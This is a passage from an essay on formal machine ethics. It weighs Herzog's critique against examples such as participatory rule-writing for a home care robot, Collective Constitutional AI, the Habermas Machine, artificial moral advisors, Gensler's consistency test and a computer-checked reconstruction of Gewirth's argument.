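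Much of Herzog's case against Tesla is therefore an objection to how the company controls and conceals its product. He partly grants this, writing that formal ethics does not by itself create the technology industry's inequalities of power, though he thinks it may be "complicit" in them. That is a fair warning to researchers who give companies a useful tool and take no interest in how they use it, but it does not show that the tool should be less formal. Tesla's driving software relies heavily on neural networks, and the redactions would be just as troubling if it relied on logic.

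Herzog's suggested remedies fit this diagnosis. He favours regulation, and thinks a company might not have to reveal all its trade secrets if it explained in plain language how its machine would act. Impartial bodies would then check that the explanation matched the code, and would probably need formal verification to do this well.

### Who has taken part so far?

Townsend and colleagues offer a procedure for turning moral principles into a robot's rules through discussion. They want to consult users, carers, advocacy groups, community leaders, lawyers and others. After drafting simple rules, the participants look for objections and add exceptions until further changes no longer seem useful. For a robot that helps people dress, one rule ends up like this:

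When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them unless she is undressed. In that case, it keeps them closed and explains why, but if she is also highly distressed, it opens them.

They think the discussion gives the rules legitimacy even if some disagreement remains. However, the article is a proof of concept. It gives no number of participants and describes no session with users, so it cannot show whether a user would want that last exception. She might be distressed because she is undressed near a window. Another sample rule has the robot close the curtains before dressing someone, unless they are on the third floor or above. A woman whose bedroom at that height faces a tower block would have noticed immediately that neighbours could see in.

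Where researchers say who wrote SLEEC rules, the writers are mostly professionals. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a study with eight professionals, including a doctor and a lawyer, who found the rules difficult and slow to write. The software did not point out typing errors or events they had forgotten to define, so they often had to guess what was wrong. The researchers have since added error checking and automatic completion, which should help. But if a doctor and a lawyer got stuck, the woman and her daughter would have needed a great deal of support. Kleijwegt and colleagues also tested their tool with professionals.

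Inviting the woman would not guarantee that the important facts came up. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) argues that participation is necessary but not sufficient. Relevant knowledge is scattered across an organisation, the people who have it may not see its moral significance, and colleagues may discount what they say outside their speciality. Gogoll's example is a developer who knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after deletion but thinks of this as a technical trade-off, not a privacy question.

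The care robot's engineers know a similar detail, which is that the robot reads the woman's answer once, when the rule takes effect. This means she cannot change her mind for a while, but she will not object if nobody has told her. Gogoll's argument is theoretical, and he does not measure how often such failures happen. A designer could still act on it by having the engineers list every delay, default setting and stored value, and going through the list with the woman.

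Members of the public have also helped to write principles for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), by Saffron Huang and colleagues, describes a project by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 US adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates, combined similar statements and trained a small model on the result. In tests, this model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on language and mathematics.

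Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from this work to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Few consultations have such a specific, traceable effect. But Anthropic and its partner set the question and edited the answers, and Anthropic decided which principle to adopt, so the participants could influence the wording but not insist on it.

AI can also mediate a discussion. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented one such system, the Habermas Machine, in *Science* in 2024. Participants wrote down their opinions, the system drafted a group statement, and it revised the draft in response to their criticisms. The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the UK. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups became less divided. This is encouraging for finding common ground, but participants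 exchanged written opinions through a machine instead of talking to each other, so the method did little to test Habermas's condition about empathy.

It may work less well where some people have power over others. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment with 96 Korean participants in groups of four, each with three seniors and one junior. Some groups had no AI. In others, a language model posted its own arguments against the emerging majority view. In the remaining groups, the model also rephrased private messages from the junior and posted them as its own.

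Passing on the juniors' messages anonymously increased their participation but made them feel less safe and less satisfied. The seniors tended to dismiss messages that seemed to come from an AI, so the juniors watched the group ignore their views and couldn't say the views were theirs. The juniors felt better when the model made only its own counterarguments. Across all the groups, 80% of final decisions matched the seniors' preferences. Because there were three seniors to one junior, that figure alone doesn't prove unfairness, but neither system was enough to shift the outcomes. Someone assessing a consultation should therefore not rely too heavily on the number of comments from users.

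The result matters here because if the robot told the woman's family "some users prefer not to receive help", her daughter could dismiss this as the manufacturer's opinion. The woman may want privacy while she makes up her mind, but she should be able to give her decision in her own name.

### Where Herzog accepts formal ethics

Herzog does not reject every use of formal ethics. He accepts it when it does one of the following:

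- It helps people to hold an inclusive moral discussion.
- It gives people an interactive way to practise ethical reflection.
- It puts into effect a clear moral consensus that people reached through inclusive debate and can continue to challenge.

Roy and Huang's program, which finds cases where two candidate rules differ, could help with discussion. The mother and daughter would label the cases separately, then talk about the ones they disagreed on. Imagining a robot that obeys its rules while being as unhelpful as possible could be a good way to reflect. The rule about calling the fire brigade nearly puts a consensus into effect.

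There is no such consensus about what to do when the woman refuses help, so Herzog's conditions seem to rule out automating that decision. Those conditions are too strict for a rule that mainly concerns one person in her own home. If she made her choice while well, after thinking about it and listening to her daughter's objections, the robot can follow a formal version of that choice even if the rest of society disagrees. Society still has to decide how far anyone may bind a robot in advance, and when a refusal no longer counts. Herzog's demand for public agreement is much more convincing for a car's behaviour at a crossing, because pedestrians cannot each choose their own setting.

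### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who wants to know whether people could take part should ask for records and, where possible, speak to users without the manufacturer present.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Application to the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rules, and will any of them live with the robot? | A list of participants by role | Potential users and carers helped to define the robot's tasks, but eight professionals wrote the rules that Feng and colleagues tested |
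| What did someone without technical training change? | The rule before and after, with the reason | The woman might add a way to tell the robot that she is stretching |
| Could people disagree safely? | Private interviews, with notes that the speaker has approved | She may not criticise her daughter's view while her daughter is listening |
| Who represented people who cannot easily speak for themselves? | Supported interviews and earlier statements of their wishes | Some users have cognitive impairments, which may get worse |
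| Can users find out what the robot will do and why it acted? | Plain explanations, independent checks against the code and a log of decisions | She should know when the robot records her answer and how long it lasts |
| Who can change a rule after the robot is installed? | A named person, a deadline for replies and notice of updates | The manufacturer should not change the ten-minute wait without telling her |
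| Does anyone look for patterns across all the robots? | Public figures for refusals, calls and injuries | These could reveal that the robots often misunderstand people with slurred speech |
| Can someone refuse the robot altogether? | An alternative that provides adequate care | She should not lose the nurse's visits because she switches it off |

A good score on one question should not make up for every failure on the others. For example, if nobody can change a rule after installation, more workshops beforehand will not help a user whose circumstances change.

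The assessor can also test the complaints procedure with a real objection, such as the woman's objection about stretching on the floor, and record how long she waits for a reply, whether the reply addresses her reason, and whether anyone with the authority to change the rule has read her objection. The company might have a good reason to keep the rule. Perhaps the robot cannot distinguish stretching from a collapse. In that case, the company should explain this to her and let her decide whether she still wants the robot.

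## Judging whether formal rules bring moral progress

Suppose the complaints procedure works. The manufacturer listens to the woman who stretches on the floor and to hundreds of other users, and over the next year its robots make far fewer unwanted calls without missing more injuries. The woman's daughter still thinks that a refusal from someone over 80 hardly counts. The nurse has stopped thinking about refusals because the robot deals with them. People who fall are better off, but it is not obvious that anyone has made moral progress.

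### Better conduct and better understanding

The philosopher Allen Buchanan, who wrote *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) with Russell Powell, counts better compliance with valid moral norms as a kind of progress, but not mere conformity. A nurse complies if she leaves a patient's letters unopened because they are private, but merely conforms if she does so because a camera is in the room. Buchanan also expects that we will need to revise our ideas of what counts as an improvement. He calls improvements in the way people make moral progress "meta-moral progress", and a complaints procedure that lets users correct a bad rule might be an example.

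In Michele Moody-Adams's account, moral beliefs progress when people gain a deeper understanding of moral concepts they already have, and practices progress when people apply that understanding in their behaviour or institutions. For example, most people have long agreed that one should not treat an adult like a child. A daughter understands this idea more deeply when she realises that it applies to her 82-year-old mother, who forgets words. Her practice also progresses when she stops answering questions on her mother's behalf.

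The robots' better record does not by itself show progress of either kind, since the manufacturer may have changed the rule only to reduce complaints. But if the people who rewrote the rule came to understand something they had missed, Moody-Adams could count it as progress, because her account includes institutions. Herzog requires more, since he thinks a society progresses when a large part of it understands why the new standard is better and acts on it.

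### Understanding why something is wrong

Herzog takes his idea of moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, explains it as a set of abilities. Suppose a nurse understands why it would be wrong to send an ambulance that a clear-headed woman has refused. The reason is that the woman knows the risk and the decision is hers. The nurse can then, at least to some extent:

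1. follow someone else's explanation of why sending it would be wrong;
2. explain this in her own words;
3. conclude that it would be wrong from the fact that the woman knows the risk and the decision is hers;
4. reach the right conclusion in a similar case, such as a man who turns down an operation;
5. give the right reason when someone tells her only that sending the ambulance would be wrong;
6. do the same for the man's operation.

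Hearing the answer from someone else does not usually give people these abilities. In Hills's example, a seriously ill friend asks you to help her die. You don't know what to do, so you ask your priest, whom you rightly admire, and follow his advice. If he is right, you now know what to do, but only he has responded to the reasons for doing it. If another friend asked you something similar, you might again not know what to do.

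Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a bare verdict like this pure moral testimony. She does not object to advice that comes with reasons, because you can weigh the reasons yourself. She also accepts that some people, including children and adults who have good grounds to distrust their own judgement, should defer to others. Karen Jones gives an example of such an adult, a man who sincerely opposes sexism but often fails to recognise it.

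A formal rule resembles the priest's verdict in that it doesn't include the reasons behind it. For example, a reader can learn from the care robot's repaired rule for falls that the robot must wait at least a minute after a refusal before calling, but not why it must wait.

Many philosophers think that understanding why something is wrong is just knowing why it is wrong. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. She thinks Hills's list is too narrow and cannot explain why first-hand experience matters. A nurse who has lain on a floor unable to get up may understand a refusal better than a more articulate colleague.

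Hills replies that the most important question is whether people can acquire understanding through testimony. Learning to swim from a description is hard, and even philosophers who class such skills as knowledge admit that they are difficult to pass on by telling. This is a good reply, and it supports Herzog's argument. If Sliwa is also right, people need experience as well as explanations, and a rule on its own provides neither.

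### Losing practice

Herzog thinks people develop moral understanding by practising, both in discussion and in their own decisions. Formal ethics keeps some people out of the discussion, and it also lets machines take over decisions that people would otherwise have had to think about, so people get less practice. Herzog compares this to reading a magazine in a self-driving car, which will not improve your sense of direction. But he says that moral deliberation, unlike a sense of direction, is something people can't manage without.

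Technology often progresses without widespread understanding. Antibiotics, for example, cure people who have no idea how they work. Herzog thinks morality is different because it is harder to know whom to trust about it and harder to see mistakes. A bad moral rule can seem fine to almost everyone who applies it, with no visible sign of failure like the cracks in a badly designed bridge. Everyone also has to make moral judgements, whereas few people ever need to develop an antibiotic.

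### The artificial moral advisor

Herzog applies this argument to a proposal by Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*. In their opening example, you want to recycle an empty cup but don't know what it is made of or where the waste from each bin goes, so you may well choose the wrong bin. Their advisor is software that would gather such facts and tell you which option best fits the moral criteria you have given it.

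The idea of the advisor is adapted from Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts, has no personal stake or passions, and judges consistently. Firth's observer would give everyone the same answer, but the advisor's answers would depend on the user and take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Experts would add filters so that it never recommended, for example, killing or stealing.

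Giubilini and Savulescu make a good case that people need help with moral judgement, since even people who believe in equality can make judgements that racist intuitions distort. In the 1990s, outbreaks of plague in India and Zaire led to military quarantines, while malaria and tuberculosis, which killed far more people, did not. Giubilini and Savulescu also expect their artificial moral advisor to make people think. A utilitarian whose advisor recommends giving away most of his income may decide to give a third, or conclude that utilitarianism demands too much. Either way, he has compared his principles with his judgements about a case and adjusted one of them.

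Herzog doubts that many users would do this. The advisor is meant for people who lack the time to work through the information, so they are unlikely to question its advice. Whoever supplies the data also decides which facts the user sees.

Hills thinks we can trust others about non-moral facts, such as where the waste from a bin goes, without losing any moral understanding, so the cup is a poor example for Herzog. But Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest a Catholic version of the software for people who want to be good Catholics and don't know which principles apply. These people would get their moral verdicts from the software, much as the person in Hills's example gets theirs from a priest.

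Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, argue that the proposal wrongly assumes people have stable values. Someone may change his views after watching the video of George Floyd's murder, and may act on outdated advice before he realises he needs to change his settings. After a friend dies alone on a bathroom floor, the woman with the care robot might want it to call for help, but the robot would still have her old answer. Liu and colleagues also worry about moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to make moral judgements through lack of practice. They point out, though, that users can reject the advice or get a second opinion.

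More recent proposals give the software a smaller role. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes advisors that ask questions and challenge assumptions so that users reach their own conclusions. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* uses several language models together. An advisor that only asked the daughter why her mother's refusal should not count would give her practice in reaching her own conclusions, provided she didn't just ask it for the answer.

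### Does a rule without reasons hold people back?

Even if Herzog is right that formal rules don't teach people why the rules are right, it doesn't follow that they impede moral progress. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) makes a similar point about Hills, that relying on moral testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and that ignoring reliable testimony may not improve anyone's understanding. Herzog needs to show that people would have deliberated if the machine had not decided for them, and that they don't make up for the lost deliberation elsewhere. That may be true of the nurse, but it isn't true when someone falls at three in the morning and nobody else is in the house.

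Laws without stated reasons have changed how people behave. Before 1967, British prosecutors had to show that alcohol had impaired someone's driving. Parliament then set a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, which the police could enforce with the help of a breath test. People can't learn from the number why drink-driving is wrong, yet over the following decades many came to see it as shameful. Publicity campaigns helped, so we can't tell how much the limit contributed, but it clearly didn't prevent the change.

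Exact rules can also protect people before everyone understands why they deserve protection. An unconscious woman needs the robot to call tonight, even if her neighbours have never thought about consent. Writing a rule can itself be a form of deliberation. When engineers wrote that the robot must not call unless the woman assents, they had to consider what it should do when she cannot answer. They might never have discussed this if they had only agreed to "respect her wishes".

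### Gensler's consistency test

Harry Gensler wanted to use logic to improve people's own moral thinking. His formal ethics has symbols for believing, desiring and "ought", but no concrete rules such as "do not kill". Its four axioms require people, roughly, to practise what they preach, judge similar cases alike, be consistent, and take the necessary means to their ends. *Gensler's Golden Rule* (jorndoe, 2022), a post on a philosophy forum, quotes his version of the golden rule: "Treat others only as you consent to being treated in the same ..."

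Suppose the daughter plans to have the robot secretly report every fall to her. She first finds out how this would affect her mother, who wants her falls kept private and would feel spied on. She then imagines being 82, living alone and caring that much about privacy. Finally, she asks whether she is willing for her own children to do the same to her in that situation. Let *D* be "she has the reports sent" and *W* be "she is willing for someone to do this to her in the same situation". Gensler's test forbids the combination

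*D* & ¬*W*.

If she is unwilling, she has to drop the plan or change her attitude. The test does not determine which.

Gensler's version of the golden rule is better than telling someone not to do anything she would be unwilling to have done to her. A nurse who is terrified of needles might be unwilling to have an injection even if it would save her life. She shouldn't conclude that she must not inject a patient, and Gensler's version lets her reconsider her unwillingness instead.

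The words "in the same situation" also answer George Bernard Shaw's familiar objection that other people's tastes may differ from ours. The daughter loves being fussed over when she is ill, but her mother hates it. The daughter would hate it too if she were in her mother's situation, which includes her mother's tastes.

But a daughter passes the test if she sincerely would not mind secret reports even in her mother's position. Gensler accepts in *GR Logic* that consistency must be combined with other things, such as knowledge, to lead reliably to right action.

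Gensler claims that this kind of formal principle can support any traditional ethical theory because it takes no side between them. The philosopher Mark Vorobej doubts that a formal approach can be neutral about the content of morality, and points to criticism of the idea that similar cases must be judged alike. For example, a daughter might feel that she must give up her job to look after her mother, but deny that another woman in exactly her position would have to. Under Gensler's formal ethics, she is inconsistent, but many people would find nothing wrong with her attitude, and some would admire it.

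Vorobej seems to be right, though the axiom is still much less controversial than most moral claims. People who accept the axiom can use the test without agreeing on a complete moral theory. The test also gives the daughter practice in imagining her mother's position, so Herzog's worry about lost practice does not apply.

### A computer-checked moral argument

Formal methods can also reveal what a moral argument assumes. Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must, on pain of contradiction, accept that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. A simplified version goes like this:

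1. I act for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. I therefore regard that purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all.
4. My freedom and well-being are therefore necessary goods for me.
5. I therefore have a right to them.
6. Every agent therefore has a right to their own freedom and well-being.

In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) rebuilt this argument in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step. Isabelle could verify the finished proof in under a second on an ordinary laptop.

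Fuenmayor and Benzmüller confirmed that the move from "I" to "every agent", which might look like the weakest step, works if one uses a special logic for words like "I". In this logic, a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone says it, as "I am here now" is.

To get as far as the right in line 5, however, they had to add premises that Gewirth had not stated:

- If something is necessarily good from an agent's point of view, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.
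- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is not actually possible.

Isabelle's model finder showed that the premises are consistent together by constructing an example with one individual and two possible worlds. But consistent premises can still be false. The premise about interference implies that if a woman cannot have well-being because of an incurable illness, somebody must be interfering with her.

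The premise about goodness is a bigger problem. A selfish person can agree that his freedom is good for him and that yours is good for you, then ask why yours *ought* to exist. The premise assumes that it ought to, which is close to what Gewirth was trying to prove. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) uses the reconstruction as a case study and calls the issues it revealed minor, but this one doesn't look minor.

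Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's proof shows exactly what someone who rejects Gewirth's conclusion has to deny. It cannot show that his theory is true, and they did not set out to defend it. Readers who work through the proof can explain why the conclusion follows, which is one of the abilities on Hills's list. Few people will read a proof in Isabelle, but Herzog himself allows that such academic work may eventually reach the public in accessible language.

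### Freezing today's morality

In 1961 Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. In 1979 Dennis Novack and colleagues published a similar survey from another American hospital, where 97% of doctors preferred to tell them. A medical robot that followed the expert consensus of 1961 would have kept the diagnosis from its patients, and patients might have grown used to that.

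In *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, Kenward and Sinclair (2021) argue that designers face a dilemma because encoding the present consensus may freeze it, while encoding reformers' values creates other problems.

Kenward and Sinclair think designers will usually choose the consensus, because people prefer machines that agree with them and companies want to sell machines. People may then consult these machines instead of listening to dissenters. Kenward and Sinclair compare this with English employment law, where rules for masters and servants survived into modern employment. The old rules were hard to change because later laws relied on them, and because people tend to find reasons to defend whatever already exists.

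When engineers encode reformers' values in a machine, it is unclear who authorised them to choose those values. Users may also resent the machine. People often dislike those who seem morally superior, and they discount the views of outsiders. Campaigners sometimes set an example by giving up something they love, which a machine cannot do.

Kenward and Sinclair use a minimal test of moral progress to avoid relying on a full moral theory. A change in people's values counts as progress if it makes catastrophic, large-scale suffering much less likely without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. Their main example is climate change, where they think today's norms are plainly inadequate.

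They admit that few machines made moral decisions at the time, so they had little direct evidence. The research on resentment concerned how people react to other people. The later experiments with the Habermas Machine and with Korean groups gave mixed evidence on whether people welcome an AI's contributions.

The worry about freezing seems better founded, but exact rules are not always hard to change. A manufacturer can correct 10,000 robots overnight. Scotland cut its alcohol limit for drivers to 50 milligrams in 2014, while England kept 80 for more than half a century. Both had the same kind of rule, so the difference came from politics. A rule is harder to change when many other rules and habits depend on it, or when nobody with authority wants to reopen it.

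### Learning from past moral change

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid the dilemma by having AI systems learn how values change. They feared that language models would reinforce today's moral blind spots, and cited a 2023 experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model affected users' own views.

They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two versions of Meta's Llama 3 language model on the texts of each century. These 18 models stood in for the people of nine centuries. The researchers used 5,104 questions to score the models on 19 dimensions of morality and worldview. They then set three tasks for methods of training an AI system:

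- keep up with people's values as the centuries pass;
- anticipate the values of later centuries;
- influence simulated people while also learning from them, without holding back their moral change.

The simplest method retrained the system on each century's preferences in turn, while two others tried to extrapolate the trend. On the second task, anticipating later values, the simplest method scored highest, with 31.7 against 31.3 and 30.1 for the extrapolating methods. With a different training technique, both extrapolating methods could beat the simplest one, but all the scores were lower. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and far from conclusive.

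They also admit that their models reflect historical values only to a limited extent. Legal documents make up more than two-thirds of the text, so some apparent changes in values may come from comparing different kinds of writing. A deeper problem is that Qiu and colleagues measure progress by closeness to later values, though they describe their approach as neutral about the direction of progress. The Atlantic slave trade grew enormously between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, and by this measure a system that anticipated its growing acceptance would have made progress.

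The people who campaigned against slavery argued that it was wrong, rather than trying to predict what the next century would believe. Anthropic's prose constitution is closer to this approach, because people can rewrite it when an argument persuades them and record the reason.

### Telling improvement from compliance

To find out how a year with the robots has changed carers, an assessor has to test them without the robots. She could recruit carers from homes with and without a robot and test them at the start and end of the year. With any robot switched off, each carer would respond to refusals staged by actors, so that nobody is at risk. The carer would then explain what to do in an unfamiliar case, such as a man with a bad chest who wants to go on smoking. Graders should not know which homes had robots.

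| Refusals handled with the robot on | With the robot off | Explanations of new cases | What has probably happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | No change | No change | The robot's rules improved, but the carers did not |
| Better | Better | No change | The carers have picked up the robot's habits |
| Better | Better | Better | The carers understand more and act on it |
| Better | Worse | Worse | The carers have come to depend on the robot |

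The homes without robots are essential, because carers may change for reasons other than the robots, such as a new training course or a news story. The assessor should also check what the carers know about falls. If they wait longer before calling only because they have learned that most falls cause no serious injury, their factual beliefs have improved, but their moral beliefs may be the same.

Another sign is whether people notice when a rule is wrong. The assessor could show carers a rule that treats silence as a refusal. Carers who understand why refusals matter will object that an unconscious person has not refused anything, while those who merely comply will follow the rule. The daughter could also try to state her mother's reasons in terms her mother accepts. If she can, she may understand more than she did a year ago, even if she still disagrees.

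All of this requires a view about what it means to handle a refusal well, and people will disagree about that. The assessor should write down her standard before she starts and have people with different views grade the same answers. If carers have improved by the daughter's standard but got worse by her mother's, the assessor should report both results instead of averaging them.

### Keeping rules open to revision

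A rule is easier to revise if people know why it is there. The designer could keep a record like this for the robot's one-minute ban on calling after a refusal:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason | A person who understands the risk may decide who comes into her home |
| Remaining objection | The daughter thinks even a minute is too long after a blow to the head |
| What would change it | Injuries get worse during the minute, or users say it is too short to count as respect |
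| What depends on it | The guardrail for refusals and the tests that readers take |
| Expiry | The ban lapses after two years unless the users' panel renews it |

Readers can now weigh the reason for the rule, so the rule is less like the priest's verdict. Later reviewers can start from the objection, even if they have never met the daughter. The list of what depends on the rule addresses the problem that kept the law of masters and servants in place.

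An expiry date prompts someone to reopen the question, but the designer must specify what happens if nobody does. If the ban lapses without review, the robot could connect the woman by voice to the person she chose, so that she is not left with a robot that has no rule for refusals. After any change, engineers should verify the design again and rerun the old test cases, since a repair for one case can bring back a fault in another. They should also keep the previous version in case the new one is worse.

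Revision can be too easy as well. If the manufacturer changed the rules every week, the woman could not learn what her robot would do, and the company could give in to whichever relatives complained most. Some rules should therefore change faster than others. If a rule leaves an unconscious woman on the floor, engineers should correct it within days. A change in how long a refusal lasts should take months, so that the people who live with the robots have time to hear about it, argue and perhaps change their minds.
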